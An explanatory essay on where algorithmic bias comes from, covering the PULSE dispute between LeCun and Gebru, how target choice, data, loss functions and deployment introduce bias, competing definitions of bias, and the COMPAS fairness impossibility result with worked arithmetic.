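# What "bias" in AI means: skewed training data or the goals a system serves

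## How a learned system is built, and the quarrel over where its bias comes from

People usually call it algorithmic bias when a computer system serves some groups worse than others, for instance by misreading darker faces or ranking women below equally able men. Most of these systems are learned. Engineers give a program many examples, called training data, instead of writing out the rules, and the program adjusts its own settings until it reproduces the patterns in them. Abeba Birhane, who heads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that the source of the bias is still fiercely disputed. One school attributes it to the training data, which may include too few dark faces or too many prejudiced hiring decisions, while another attributes it to what people built the system to do and for whom.

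### The PULSE dispute

The two schools argued in June 2020 over a pixelated picture of Barack Obama. Researchers at Duke University had published PULSE, a program that turns a small, blocky image of a face into a sharp one. On 20 June a Twitter user gave it the picture of Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. It also produced white faces from pictures of Lucy Liu and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020).

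PULSE generates a plausible sharp face from a blurred one. It cannot recover the lost detail, because many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image. As Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) explain in *PULSE*, the program takes a random face from a face generator called StyleGAN, shrinks it, and measures how far the result differs from the blurred input. It then alters the face step by step until the shrunken version matches the input. Researchers at the chip company Nvidia built StyleGAN, which learned what faces look like from a collection of photographs on Flickr.

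Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Facebook's chief AI scientist, offered an explanation: "ML systems are biased when data is biased" (ML is machine learning). He wrote that the Flickr photographs showed mainly white people and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that she was sick of this framing: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Both messages appear in Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020). Gebru pointed him to a tutorial she had given at a computer vision conference, and VentureBeat quoted her main message from it: "Fairness is about society as well".

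Andrey Kurenkov's *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion*, which The Gradient published in 2020, is the fullest record of what followed. On 22 June LeCun wrote that he had never said systems are biased *only* when data is biased. He listed five causes of bias: the data, the features (the details about each case that a model receives), the architecture of the model, the objective function, and the way people deploy the system. He maintained that PULSE's bias clearly came from the data. He also argued more broadly that engineers used to introduce their own bias when they designed features by hand, whereas modern networks learn features from raw input, and "this leaves us with data as the primary source of bias". The engineer Maxim Raginsky called that "a bold assertion that needs proof".

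By the end of the second day, LeCun had accepted that bias has causes other than data and was arguing only about which causes matter most. The popular version of the quarrel, in which one side blames data alone, is therefore wrong from that point on. LeCun was also discussing skew in a model's output, while Gebru was discussing harm to people, which can occur without any such skew. Gebru broke off the exchange before they cleared up this difference, and within a week LeCun had left Twitter, asking people to stop attacking her.

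Later experiments partly support LeCun on PULSE. Menon and colleagues had already looked for causes other than the generator. They widened and narrowed the region of StyleGAN's possible faces that PULSE searches, and they restarted the search from many random points, but neither seemed to matter. They also checked whether PULSE failed to find matches for some groups. It succeeded for 79% of Black faces and 83% of white ones, too small a gap to explain the Obama picture. That left StyleGAN, whose faces were white 72.6% of the time in an earlier count by other researchers. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed, telling The Verge that he had got more varied faces from the same blurred Obama and the same StyleGAN by searching differently. But he showed only a few pictures, and he himself warned against judging an algorithm from so few.

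Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) provided better evidence in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*. They ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats. It turned 80% of the cats into dogs and only 2% of the dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, the errors flipped. The skew in the output was far larger than the skew in the data. To see how this can happen, suppose a blurred picture looks twice as much like a cat as like a dog. Dogs are four times as common, so the weights are 0.8 × 1 for dog and 0.2 × 2 for cat, and the chance of a dog is 0.8 / 1.2, or two in three. A program that always gives the most likely answer will answer "dog". If no blurred picture is more cat-like than this one, it will answer "dog" every time, and cats will fall from a fifth of the data to none of the output. Jalal and colleagues proposed changing the rule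 for choosing an answer while keeping the same data. Their method, called posterior sampling, draws the answer at random in proportion to the odds, so here it would yield a cat one time in three.

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of LeCun's remark. The researchers trained PULSE and four other methods twice, once on a set of faces that was more than 80% white and once on a set with seven racial groups in roughly equal numbers. They then used a separate classifier to count how often a sharpened face belonged to a different group from the original. With the balanced set, the rate fell only from 65% to 59% for PULSE, but from 68% to 36% for a method built on diffusion models. For posterior sampling it hardly changed, from 33% to 31%, because it was already low. When the researchers fed in images too coarse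 to carry any sign of race, PULSE produced almost only white faces after training on the mostly white set. After training on the balanced set, it produced no white faces, and nearly all came out "Southeast Asian" or "Latino Hispanic".

LeCun was right that changing the training photographs changes the faces the system produces. If he also meant that a balanced set of photographs is enough to produce balanced results, the evidence supports him less. The comparison also has a flaw, because the balanced set was about four times as large (87,000 pictures against 20,000), and some of the improvement may come from the extra pictures.

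### From a problem to a score

PULSE is an unusual example for this argument because everyone agrees that a blurred photo of Obama should come out as Obama. Most systems that sort people have no agreed right answer to check against. Suppose a chain of shops wants software that scores job applicants.

The chain loses many new staff within months, and replacing them is expensive. The system's purpose, meaning what the organisation wants from it, is to reduce spending on replacements. The chain could raise wages or offer better shifts, but it decides to pick different applicants instead. That choice comes before any data. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosopher's analysis of the LeCun-Gebru quarrel, Stinson (2022) counts choosing the problem as the earliest point at which bias can enter.

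Next the chain needs a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Managers say they want "good" employees, but the personnel files record months in the job, sales per shift and a supervisor's yearly rating. Any of these would be a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the managers care about. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that reasonable people will disagree about which definition of "good" to use, and that some definitions may disadvantage legally protected groups more than others. Their example was Evolv, a company whose software estimated which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. In a segregated country that distance also tracks race, so the company left it out, but others kept using it. Even if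 nothing is wrong with the records, an applicant with a long bus ride may score badly when the target is months in the job, however well she sells.

The next step is collecting examples, where two faults can look alike but need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two engineers. One has a smile detector that often misses women's smiles. She adds pictures of women until they match the men in number, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates low. He adds more records of women, but nothing changes, because his model is trained to predict ratings given by human assessors. If assessors rate women half a point below men for the same work, going from a hundred women's records to ten thousand only makes the estimate of that half-point gap more precise.

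With the examples in hand, engineers choose a type of model and a loss function, the formula for the model's error that training makes as small as possible. In general form it is

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples, xᵢ is what the chain knows about employee i, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the recorded outcome, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between the two. The simplest penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Birhane notes that a loss of this kind, which treats all errors equally, can favour the majority. Imagine 900 younger and 100 older past employees. One candidate rule relies on recent certificates and is wrong about 10% of the younger group and 50% of the older, which makes 90 + 50 = 140 errors. Another also takes experience into account and is wrong about 20% of each, which makes 180 + 20 = 200. Training picks the first rule,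 and for older applicants it is no better than a coin toss. Now count every error about an older employee nine times. The first rule scores 90 + 450 = 540, the second 180 + 180 = 360, and training picks the second.

That example changed neither the data nor the target, yet copying each older employee's file nine times would have given exactly the same sums. In 2020 LeCun recommended equalising how often each category appears during training as a remedy, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this too is an algorithmic choice. The arithmetic supports Rubinsteyn's point. Correcting the data and correcting the loss can be the same act at this stage, so it makes little sense to ask which of them was "really" at fault.

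Testing can hide all of this. If the chain tries the first rule on another thousand people with the same mix of ages, it will find 86% accuracy and think the rule works well. Similarly, Menon and colleagues measured PULSE's quality on a standard set of celebrity portraits and noticed its bias only on pictures from outside that set. Deborah Raji, who studies accountability in AI, told The Verge that the negligence of not testing for the bias was "astounding".

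Finally, people use the score. The chain may have meant it to decide whom to interview first, but a busy manager may reject everyone below 60. Stinson gives an example that involves no machine learning. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons to start. Alphabetical order is harmless at a conference desk, but it did harm here because it determined who had to wait for a scarce resource, and a better dataset would not have helped. A hiring score also affects later training data, since the people the chain hires this year supply next year's examples.

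### Two views of the cause

The data-centred view holds that harmful bias comes mainly from skewed or prejudiced training data and that the data is the best place to correct it. In its strongest form, the argument is that a modern network starts with almost no assumptions about people and picks up whatever regularities its examples contain. If its results are worse for one group, the examples are therefore the most likely reason, and engineers can change examples quickly, unlike the habits of managers. LeCun has been the most visible proponent of this view, and in 2020 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told VentureBeat that AI bias is generally the result of biased data. The legal paper *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) gave the view a slogan, "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with", although the paper puts the definition of the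 problem ahead of the data.

The first premise is the doubtful one. A network may start without assumptions about people, but the loss its engineers choose and the rule it uses to settle on an answer shift groups from the position the data gave them, as the cat example shows. LeCun's later statements are also hard to reconcile with a purely data-centred reading. "There is no such thing as an unbiased AI system", he told a United Nations audience in 2026, in a speech that Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He still wanted more varied data, with every country contributing its own cultural material, but his main complaint was that a handful of companies own the systems.

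According to the goal-centred view, harm comes mainly from the goal people set for a system and the assumptions behind that choice. The view has a narrow form and a wide one, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

The narrow claim is that somebody chose the wrong target. The chain said it wanted good sales staff but measured how long people stayed, when it should have predicted sales or skill. Barocas and Selbst make this argument about hiring, and so do Suresh and Guttag, who object that the phrase "biased data" covers too many separate problems to help fix any of them. This claim is not always easy to separate from the data-centred view. Suresh and Guttag treat a prejudiced supervisor's rating as a poor proxy, while Barocas and Selbst treat much the same thing as a tainted example. One way to decide is to ask whether an honest and exact record of the same quantity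 would remove the harm. It would for the ratings, so the fault there is in the data, but it would not for months in the job, so the fault there is in the choice of target.

The wide claim is that the target was chosen deliberately, as a firm that wanted to spend less on replacing staff would choose months in the job. On this view, the problem is the firm's aim, or the ideology that makes it seem natural to screen out people with long bus rides and leave wages unchanged. Gebru's remark about society suggests this view, as does the work of Birhane and the sociologist Ruha Benjamin. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, adds that blaming the data can be a way to deflect responsibility, since it places the source of the problem outside AI. Stinson cautions both camps that locating bias in a system does not establish who is to blame for it.

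If the narrow claim is right, a better target should reduce the harm without changing the firm or its aims. If the wide claim is right, the harm may survive every technical repair, and a more accurate system may even make it worse. The wide claim is harder to test, and its advocates sometimes pick weak examples. An O'Reilly essay on the dispute argued that a properly trained PULSE would be more dangerous than the faulty one, because people pixelate faces to protect their identity and the program would undo that. But PULSE invents its faces, as The Verge had pointed out, so they don't identify anyone. The essay's other example is stronger. A payday lender could use software that sets interest rates with perfect mathematical fairness between groups, and it would still be profiting from its customers' poverty.

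## What the word bias means

LeCun and Gebru argued past each other partly because they used the word "bias" differently. Writers on AI use it in at least four senses, and a system can be biased in one sense but not the others.

### Four senses

Statisticians call a method biased if its estimates are too high or too low on average. In symbols, bias = E[θ̂] − θ, where θ is the true value, θ̂ is the method's estimate, and E is the average over many repetitions. Stinson imagines a survey of people's height whose organisers pin the sign-up sheet near the top of a noticeboard. Tall people sign up more often, so the average comes out too high, and a longer sheet in the same place won't correct it. The survey is biased in the statistical sense even though it does short people no wrong.

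Psychologists, like most people in conversation, use "bias" to mean a prejudiced attitude. In this sense, a supervisor who expects less of women is biased even if she never rates one.

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum use the word differently in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), a paper that much later work builds on. They call a system biased if it discriminates unfairly, whether or not its designers meant it to. A system discriminates unfairly if it denies some people a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on "grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

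In the fourth sense, bias is a departure from some standard of equal treatment. A referee who penalises one team for something he lets the other do is biased in this way, as is a coin that lands heads more often than tails.

The shop chain that scores applicants by how long they are likely to stay shows that a system can be biased in one sense but not in another. If its model predicts months in the job correctly for every group, it has no statistical bias, and perhaps no manager has anything against people who live far away. Yet two applicants who sell equally well get different scores because one has a longer bus ride, which breaks a standard of equal treatment. Since distance also correlates with race, many people would call the scoring unfair discrimination as well. Conversely, a bigoted manager may order software that shows no skew.

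Friedman and Nissenbaum divided unfair discrimination by computers into three kinds by source. Preexisting bias was already present in society or in the people who made the system, whether they knew it or not. Technical bias comes from the design, as when a small screen hides some options or a programmer turns a vague idea into a crude rule. Emergent bias appears once people use the system, for instance when a machine gives written instructions to people who cannot read.

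Stinson doubts that these categories are fine enough. Her example is Street Bump, a phone app that reported jolts during car rides so that a city could send out road repair crews. Smartphones were more common in rich neighbourhoods, so those neighbourhoods reported more potholes. She asks whether the bias was preexisting, because wealth was already unequal; technical, because the app needed certain phones; or emergent, because the designers had misjudged who would use it. One could answer that it was all three, since a failure can have several causes. But then the categories would not help decide which cause was the real one, and that is what the data-centred and goal-centred schools disagree about.

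*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) defines bias more generally as a systematic deviation in an algorithm's output, performance or impact from some norm or standard. The kind of bias depends on the standard. The paper's running example is a university that predicts which students will succeed. If the predictions depart from the records of past students, they are statistically biased. If they depend on a student's gender in an illegitimate way, they are morally biased, even when they fit the records perfectly. How the university uses the predictions also matters. A low forecast hurts a student if the university uses it to refuse her admission, but the same algorithm may help her if the university uses it to offer tutoring.

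*AI biases as asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2025) argues that defining bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad. Every crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and a failed try-out deviates from the standard for the team, but nobody calls either one biased. The paper uses a narrower definition from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022), in which a bias is a violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. A symmetry standard requires people to treat like cases alike in some respect.

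*Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a basketball referee who gets a rule wrong. A player with the ball commits a foul by running into a defender who is standing still, but if the defender steps sideways into his path, the foul is the defender's. This referee always blames the player with the ball, and he makes the mistake equally often for both teams. He counts as biased if bias is any systematic departure from a norm, but the reviewer objects that he is merely incompetent. The symmetry definition also implies that he isn't biased, because both teams suffer alike. Still, somebody could correctly complain that he is biased against attacking players. That complaint appeals to a different symmetry, between attackers and defenders instead of between teams.

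On this definition, a bias need not be bad. A model that predicts a higher risk of heart disease for older patients treats age groups differently and is right to do so. Waters and Honenberger give three reasons why an asymmetry may be unacceptable: it makes the system less accurate, it distributes something unfairly, or it breaks a valid rule of procedure. Several can apply at once. In their example, a food charity has promised to rank requests by need and then by distance, but its staff quietly put some districts at the bottom of the list. The charity breaks its own rule and is probably unfair too. Waters and Honenberger advise anyone who calls a system biased to name the symmetry it breaks and explain what is wrong with breaking it.

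The definition also excludes some wrongs. The review repeats a football player's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated everyone the same, like dogs. If so, Lombardi was unbiased but still treated his players badly. Fazelpour and Danks call such harms non-comparative because everyone is worse off and no group is favoured over another. The payday lender that charges every group the same ruinous rate does this kind of harm. "Bias" is a poor word for such cases, which people who hold the goal-centred view often have in mind.

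### Where the bias sits and who answers for it

Stinson separates two questions that people conflated in the dispute over PULSE. The first is where in a system the bias is, which could be the choice of problem, the data, the design of the algorithm, the finished model or its use. The second is who, if anyone, is responsible. To address the second, she borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between recklessness, which is knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one ought to have noticed.

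Stinson's Toronto case shows why the two questions need separate answers. School boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically by surname and ran out of teachers before they reached Z. In US census data from 2000, Stinson found that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so the rule was bound to sort pupils partly by race. The bias was in the rule and its use, and correcting the data could not have removed it because the list of names was already correct. On responsibility, Stinson leaves open whether the boards should have foreseen the problem.

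She is less forgiving about a 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a classifier to tell convicted criminals from other people by their ID photographs. Nothing suggests they meant harm, but she calls the study negligent because plenty had already been written about the failure of such methods in the nineteenth century and about prejudice in who gets convicted.

The bias in the British school-leaving grades of 2020 came from the model. After the pandemic cancelled the exams, the authorities used a statistical model to adjust teachers' grades. The model tied pupils' grades closely to their school's past results. If no one at a school had ever earned the top grade, the model could not award it to anyone there, however good the pupil. On average, pupils at private schools gained and pupils at state schools in poor areas lost. Stinson points out that the data included every school's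 results and that exam results are arguably less prejudiced than teachers' opinions.

Asking whether harm comes from data or from goals is mainly asking where it started, and the answer doesn't settle who is to blame. An engineer who traces a fault to the training photographs hasn't cleared anyone, because somebody chose the photographs. A critic who blames the firm because the fault came from a cost-saving target still has to show that the firm knew, or should have known, what the target would do.

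### Does the word turn an algorithm into a person?

Some critics would rather drop the word. In an essay for Data & Society, a research institute, Kinjal Dave asks why people say "algorithmic bias" when they mean algorithmic racism or sexism, and looks for the answer in the history of social psychology. She begins with the journalist Walter Lippmann, whose *Public Opinion* (1922) made "stereotype" the name for a distorted mental picture of a group. Lippmann thought people get these pictures from their culture, but he said little about how culture and institutions supply them. In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that stereotypes serve to justify how people treat members of a category. Later psychologists described bias as an implicit and inevitable part of how the mind sorts the world. By then, Dave says, "bias" had lost the disapproval that Lippmann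 attached to stereotypes, and it still referred to one person's perceptions.

She concludes that calling an algorithm biased treats it "as if it were a flawed individual, rather than an institutional force". Schools, businesses and governments use algorithms to carry out their policies, so she would rather start from "institutional racism". Kwame Ture and Charles Hamilton coined that term in 1967 to describe how established institutions produce unequal outcomes for racial groups.

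Dave's account of what the word means doesn't hold up well. Friedman and Nissenbaum defined bias by its outcome and explicitly allowed that it could come from society at large. Fazelpour and Danks apply the word to algorithms that mirror structural inequalities, and Kelly applies it to coins. None of these uses implies a mind with bad attitudes. Dave also traces only one branch of the word's history, and statisticians' use of the word doesn't come from Lippmann.

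Dave's argument works better as a warning about what people tend to think when they hear the word. Stinson offers some support for this. In 2019 LeCun shared a newspaper article arguing that biased data is easier to fix than biased people, and she takes this as typical of AI researchers, who blame either people or data, preferably data. Institutions aren't among the options. It would take an experiment to show whether another word would change anyone's mind, and Dave offers a history instead. Dave is also right that people don't care equally about all biases. The symmetry definition supports this, because it counts so many things as asymmetries that people can't tell from the word alone which ones to worry about.

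Dave's distinction between individuals and structures is different from the one between data and goals. Structures here are the institutions and rules that can disadvantage a group even if nobody is prejudiced. Both individual and structural bias can occur in either the data or the goals, as these invented examples show.

| | The fault lies in the data | The fault lies in the goal |
|---|---|---|
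| Individual | Prejudiced labellers: supervisors mark women half a point too low, and a hiring model learns to do the same. | An opinionated owner: the man who owns a chatbot orders his engineers to make it agree with him. |
| Structural | Records of unequal spending: a hospital's model judges how ill people are partly from their past bills, so patients whose care nobody paid for look healthy. | A cost-cutting agency: a benefits office with a shrinking budget buys software to find claims it can refuse, although none of its staff dislikes the claimants. |

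Fazelpour and Danks describe both kinds of data fault in their example of a university. If staff judge minority students unfairly, the records are wrong, because those students do as well as the others. If racism at the university makes it harder for minority students to succeed, the records are accurate, and a model trained on them will still predict that the next minority student is likely to fail. So someone who holds the data-centred view can accept everything Dave says about institutions. A goal-centred critic, meanwhile, may be blaming a single rich man rather than an institution.

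Of the four examples, unequal spending is the hardest to classify. It is a data problem as long as the bills serve only as evidence of illness. If the hospital trained its model to predict the bills and treated the prediction as a measure of illness, the harm would remain even if the bills were perfectly accurate, and the fault would lie in the choice of target.

### Unbiased by which standard?

According to The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, an SAT score is an unbiased measure of how well someone takes the SAT. It can be biased only as a measure of something else, such as how well that person will do at college. Calling a system unbiased therefore means little until somebody names the standard. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. Judges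 use such scores when deciding on bail and sometimes on sentences.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants high-risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants low-risk, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants given that label reoffended.

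Both sides had their sums more or less right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can satisfy Northpointe's standard and ProPublica's together, short of perfect prediction. Her proof rests on an identity between four quantities, each measured within one group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends.
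- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it labels high-risk. ProPublica wanted both error rates to be equal.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1−FNR) of them high-risk. For every correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of people wrongly labeled high-risk, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

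In this example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 25%, and a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in both groups.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 300 | 150 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 200 | 100 |
| PPV | 300 of 500 = 60% | 150 of 250 = 60% |
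| FPR | 200 of 500 = 40% | 100 of 750 = 13% |

People who won't reoffend are three times as likely to be labeled high-risk if they are in the first group (40% versus 13%), although the label is equally reliable in both groups. Lowering the first group's rate to 13% creates another problem. If the tool still catches 60% of reoffenders, the PPV (the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend) rises to 82% in the first group, and "high-risk" means something different for each group. If the PPV stays at 60%, the tool has to miss 80% of the first group's reoffenders instead of 40%.

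In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. Together with ProPublica's error rates, the identity gives a PPV of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. So Northpointe's equality was only approximate, and *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) retested the gap and found it statistically significant. By Northpointe's own standard, the high-risk label was slightly too harsh on white defendants. Raising their PPV to match, with the same share of missed reoffenders, would cut their false positive rate to about 20% and widen the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica criticized.

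Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high-risk" too low, counting every score above 4, and should have used 7. Chouldechova tried the higher cutoff and found that the error rates still differed substantially.

Statistical parity, which requires the tool to label the same share of each group high-risk, also conflicts with equal error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a tool can satisfy both only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool guesses at random. The share of a group labeled high-risk is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's base rate and TPR is the share of reoffenders the tool catches (1−FNR). When FPR and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, the shares can match only if TPR equals FPR. The tool then flags reoffenders and everyone else equally often, so its labels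 carry no information about who will reoffend.

Arithmetic cannot determine which standard to use. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is an ethical and social notion, and that the harm depends on what happens to people given the label. Under a simple policy she considers, high-risk defendants get the longest penalty allowed and low-risk defendants the shortest. If those are three years and one year, the average non-reoffender in the table's first group serves 1 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.8 years, and in the second, where the unrounded rate is 0.133, about 1 + 2 × 0.133 = 1.27 years, a difference of more than six months. But if a high-risk label brings help in finding work, a false alarm does the defendant little harm, and the people to worry about are those the tool wrongly labels low-risk.

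The base rates are also open to dispute, because they count new arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. They classify the bias of COMPAS as social because it comes from policing that falls more heavily on some groups. In their view, the arrest records are a fair sample of arrests, so collecting more of them would not reduce the bias.

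They also quantify the dispute between the two schools, attributing 79% of the bias to the data and 21% to the model. This split isn't very reliable. COMPAS is a trade secret, so they trained their own model. The "data" in their comparison are COMPAS's own scores, so any bias that COMPAS's formula added is counted as bias in the data. The percentages are also miscalculated. By their measure, the disparity grew from 0.518 in the data to 0.625 in the model's output, an increase of 21%, but the added part is only 17% of the total.

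### Does debiasing add bias?

In December 2020 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos published an opinion piece subtitled "'Debiasing' algorithms actually means adding bias". He argued that algorithms are mathematical formulas that have no knowledge of race or gender and can no more be sexist than y = ax + b can. In his view, efforts to correct them add political preferences that weren't there before. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020), in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, thought Domingos was half right.

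The claim that formulas cannot be biased is the weaker half. Gelman replied that if x is biased, ax + b will be biased too. Domingos could answer that the fault then lies in x, which is the purest form of the data-centred view. However, a procedure can favour one group even when its data are accurate. Stinson cites an experiment on k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by keeping the total distance to the cluster centres small. Ghadiri and colleagues (2021) gave it artificial data with a large, spread-out group and a small group some way off, and asked for two clusters. It put both centres inside the large group, leaving the small group without one. When they changed the quantity that the method minimises, each group got its own centre.

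The claim about debiasing is true in the statistical sense, as long as the records are accurate. Suppose two groups actually reoffend at rates of 50% and 25%, and a statistically unbiased model predicts exactly those rates. If an engineer forces the average prediction to 37.5% for both groups, she makes the model statistically biased, because it now underestimates the first group's risk by 12.5 percentage points and overestimates the second's by the same amount.

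If the records are wrong, the same kind of correction can remove statistical bias. When supervisors rate women 0.5 points too low, adding 0.5 brings the ratings closer to the truth. But as Gelman says, people seldom know how large a bias is. If the real shortfall was 0.2 and the engineer adds 0.5, women's ratings end up 0.3 too high, which is a bigger error than the original one.

Unfair discrimination is different from statistical bias. The shop chain's forecasts of who will stay may be perfectly accurate, and ignoring the bus ride may make them less so, which adds bias in the statistical sense. But ignoring it also removes a ground for rejecting people that many would call unreasonable, so the system becomes less biased in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense.

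Whether Domingos is right about a particular correction therefore often depends on something the data can't show. The Gradient describes two assumptions that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian identified in 2016 beneath most technical work on fairness. The first is that the records reflect people's real qualities reasonably well, and the second is that the groups are alike in those qualities, so any difference in the records comes from how they were measured. Forcing equal outcomes introduces error under the first assumption but corrects it under the second. COMPAS may fall between the two, with arrest records exaggerating a real difference between groups. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, who favour correcting such tools, concede that a correction could then go too far or not far enough.

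## Bias that comes from the data

A correction can remove error or add it, depending on what is wrong with the records. People who blame "biased data" may mean any of four faults, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### Four faults in the records

A sample is unrepresentative if it has too few examples of something the system will later have to process. A standard example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers have long used to train and compare vision systems. About 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China, according to Suresh and Guttag. A program trained on ImageNet recognises bridegrooms less reliably in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America. The same problem can occur even when a sample matches the population, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will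 make up only about 5% of the sample, and that may be too little for a model to learn from.

Accurate records can also be unwelcome because they describe an unequal past. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have matched the facts, but Google chose to show more. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. It fits awkwardly under the heading of data because the records contain no errors to correct. Deciding whether search results should mirror the present means deciding what the search engine is for. Leavy, O'Sullivan and Siapera go further in *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They argue that every dataset about people reflects somebody's view of the world. They want the people who assemble datasets to choose which ideas about race, gender and class a system should pass on, which means changing the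 data in order to change the system's goal.

Mismeasurement means that the recorded value differs from the real one, and it does the most damage when the size of the difference depends on the group. Suresh and Guttag mention a factory that watches some workers more closely than others. If every worker gets 5% of tasks wrong, but supervisors catch 40% of the mistakes in one group and 80% in the other, the recorded error rates will be 2% and 4%. A model trained on these records will rate the closely watched group as twice as careless. If managers respond by watching that group even more closely, the recorded gap will widen although nobody's work has changed. Random mistakes in recording outcomes are less serious because they tend to cancel out as records accumulate.

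Prejudiced labelling occurs when the people who supply the answers a model learns to copy judge unfairly. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, gives the example of a model that learns from an employer's past decisions. If the employer used to reject women, the model can learn to reject them too.

More examples fixed the smile detector, because the problem was its sample, but they didn't fix the model that copied unfair ratings. Hospital records can have both problems at once. Test results may exist only for patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to test, and doctors more often miss a condition in women when its symptoms include pain that patients have to report themselves. Testing a random sample of patients would fix the first problem, but not the second if the diagnosis still depended on how seriously a doctor took a woman's account of her pain.

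### How a small share becomes a large error

Suppose the true value is 10 for 90% of cases and 20 for the other 10%, and a model has to give a single prediction, c, for all of them. Its average squared error is

L(c) = 0.9(c − 10)² + 0.1(c − 20)².

Suppose 90% of the training data comes from a majority group whose correct value is 10, and 10% comes from a minority group whose correct value is 20. A model that can't tell the groups apart has to predict a single value, c, for both. Its average squared error is 0.9(c − 10)² + 0.1(c − 20)², which is smallest where the slope, 1.8(c − 10) + 0.2(c − 20), equals zero, at c = 11. The majority's squared error is then 1 and the minority's is 81. Engineers can instead count each group equally or give the model a way to tell the groups apart.

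| | Prediction | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority | Average over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case counts equally | 11 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Each group counts equally | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The model can tell the groups apart | 10 or 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Weighting the two groups equally raises the error for nine people in ten from 1 to 25 and nearly triples the average error. Telling the groups apart removes the error without extra records. Collecting more records in the same proportions would leave the prediction at 11, even with 90,000 cases of one kind and 10,000 of the other. The sample need not be faulty either, because 10% may be the minority's true share of the population.

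Doctors use a blood measurement called HbA1c to diagnose and monitor diabetes, and studies suggest that its levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between men and women. Suresh and Guttag conclude that a single model for everybody may be wrong for every group, even if the training data contains equal numbers of each. They call this aggregation bias. Removing ethnicity and sex from the records does not fix it, though doing so may seem fair.

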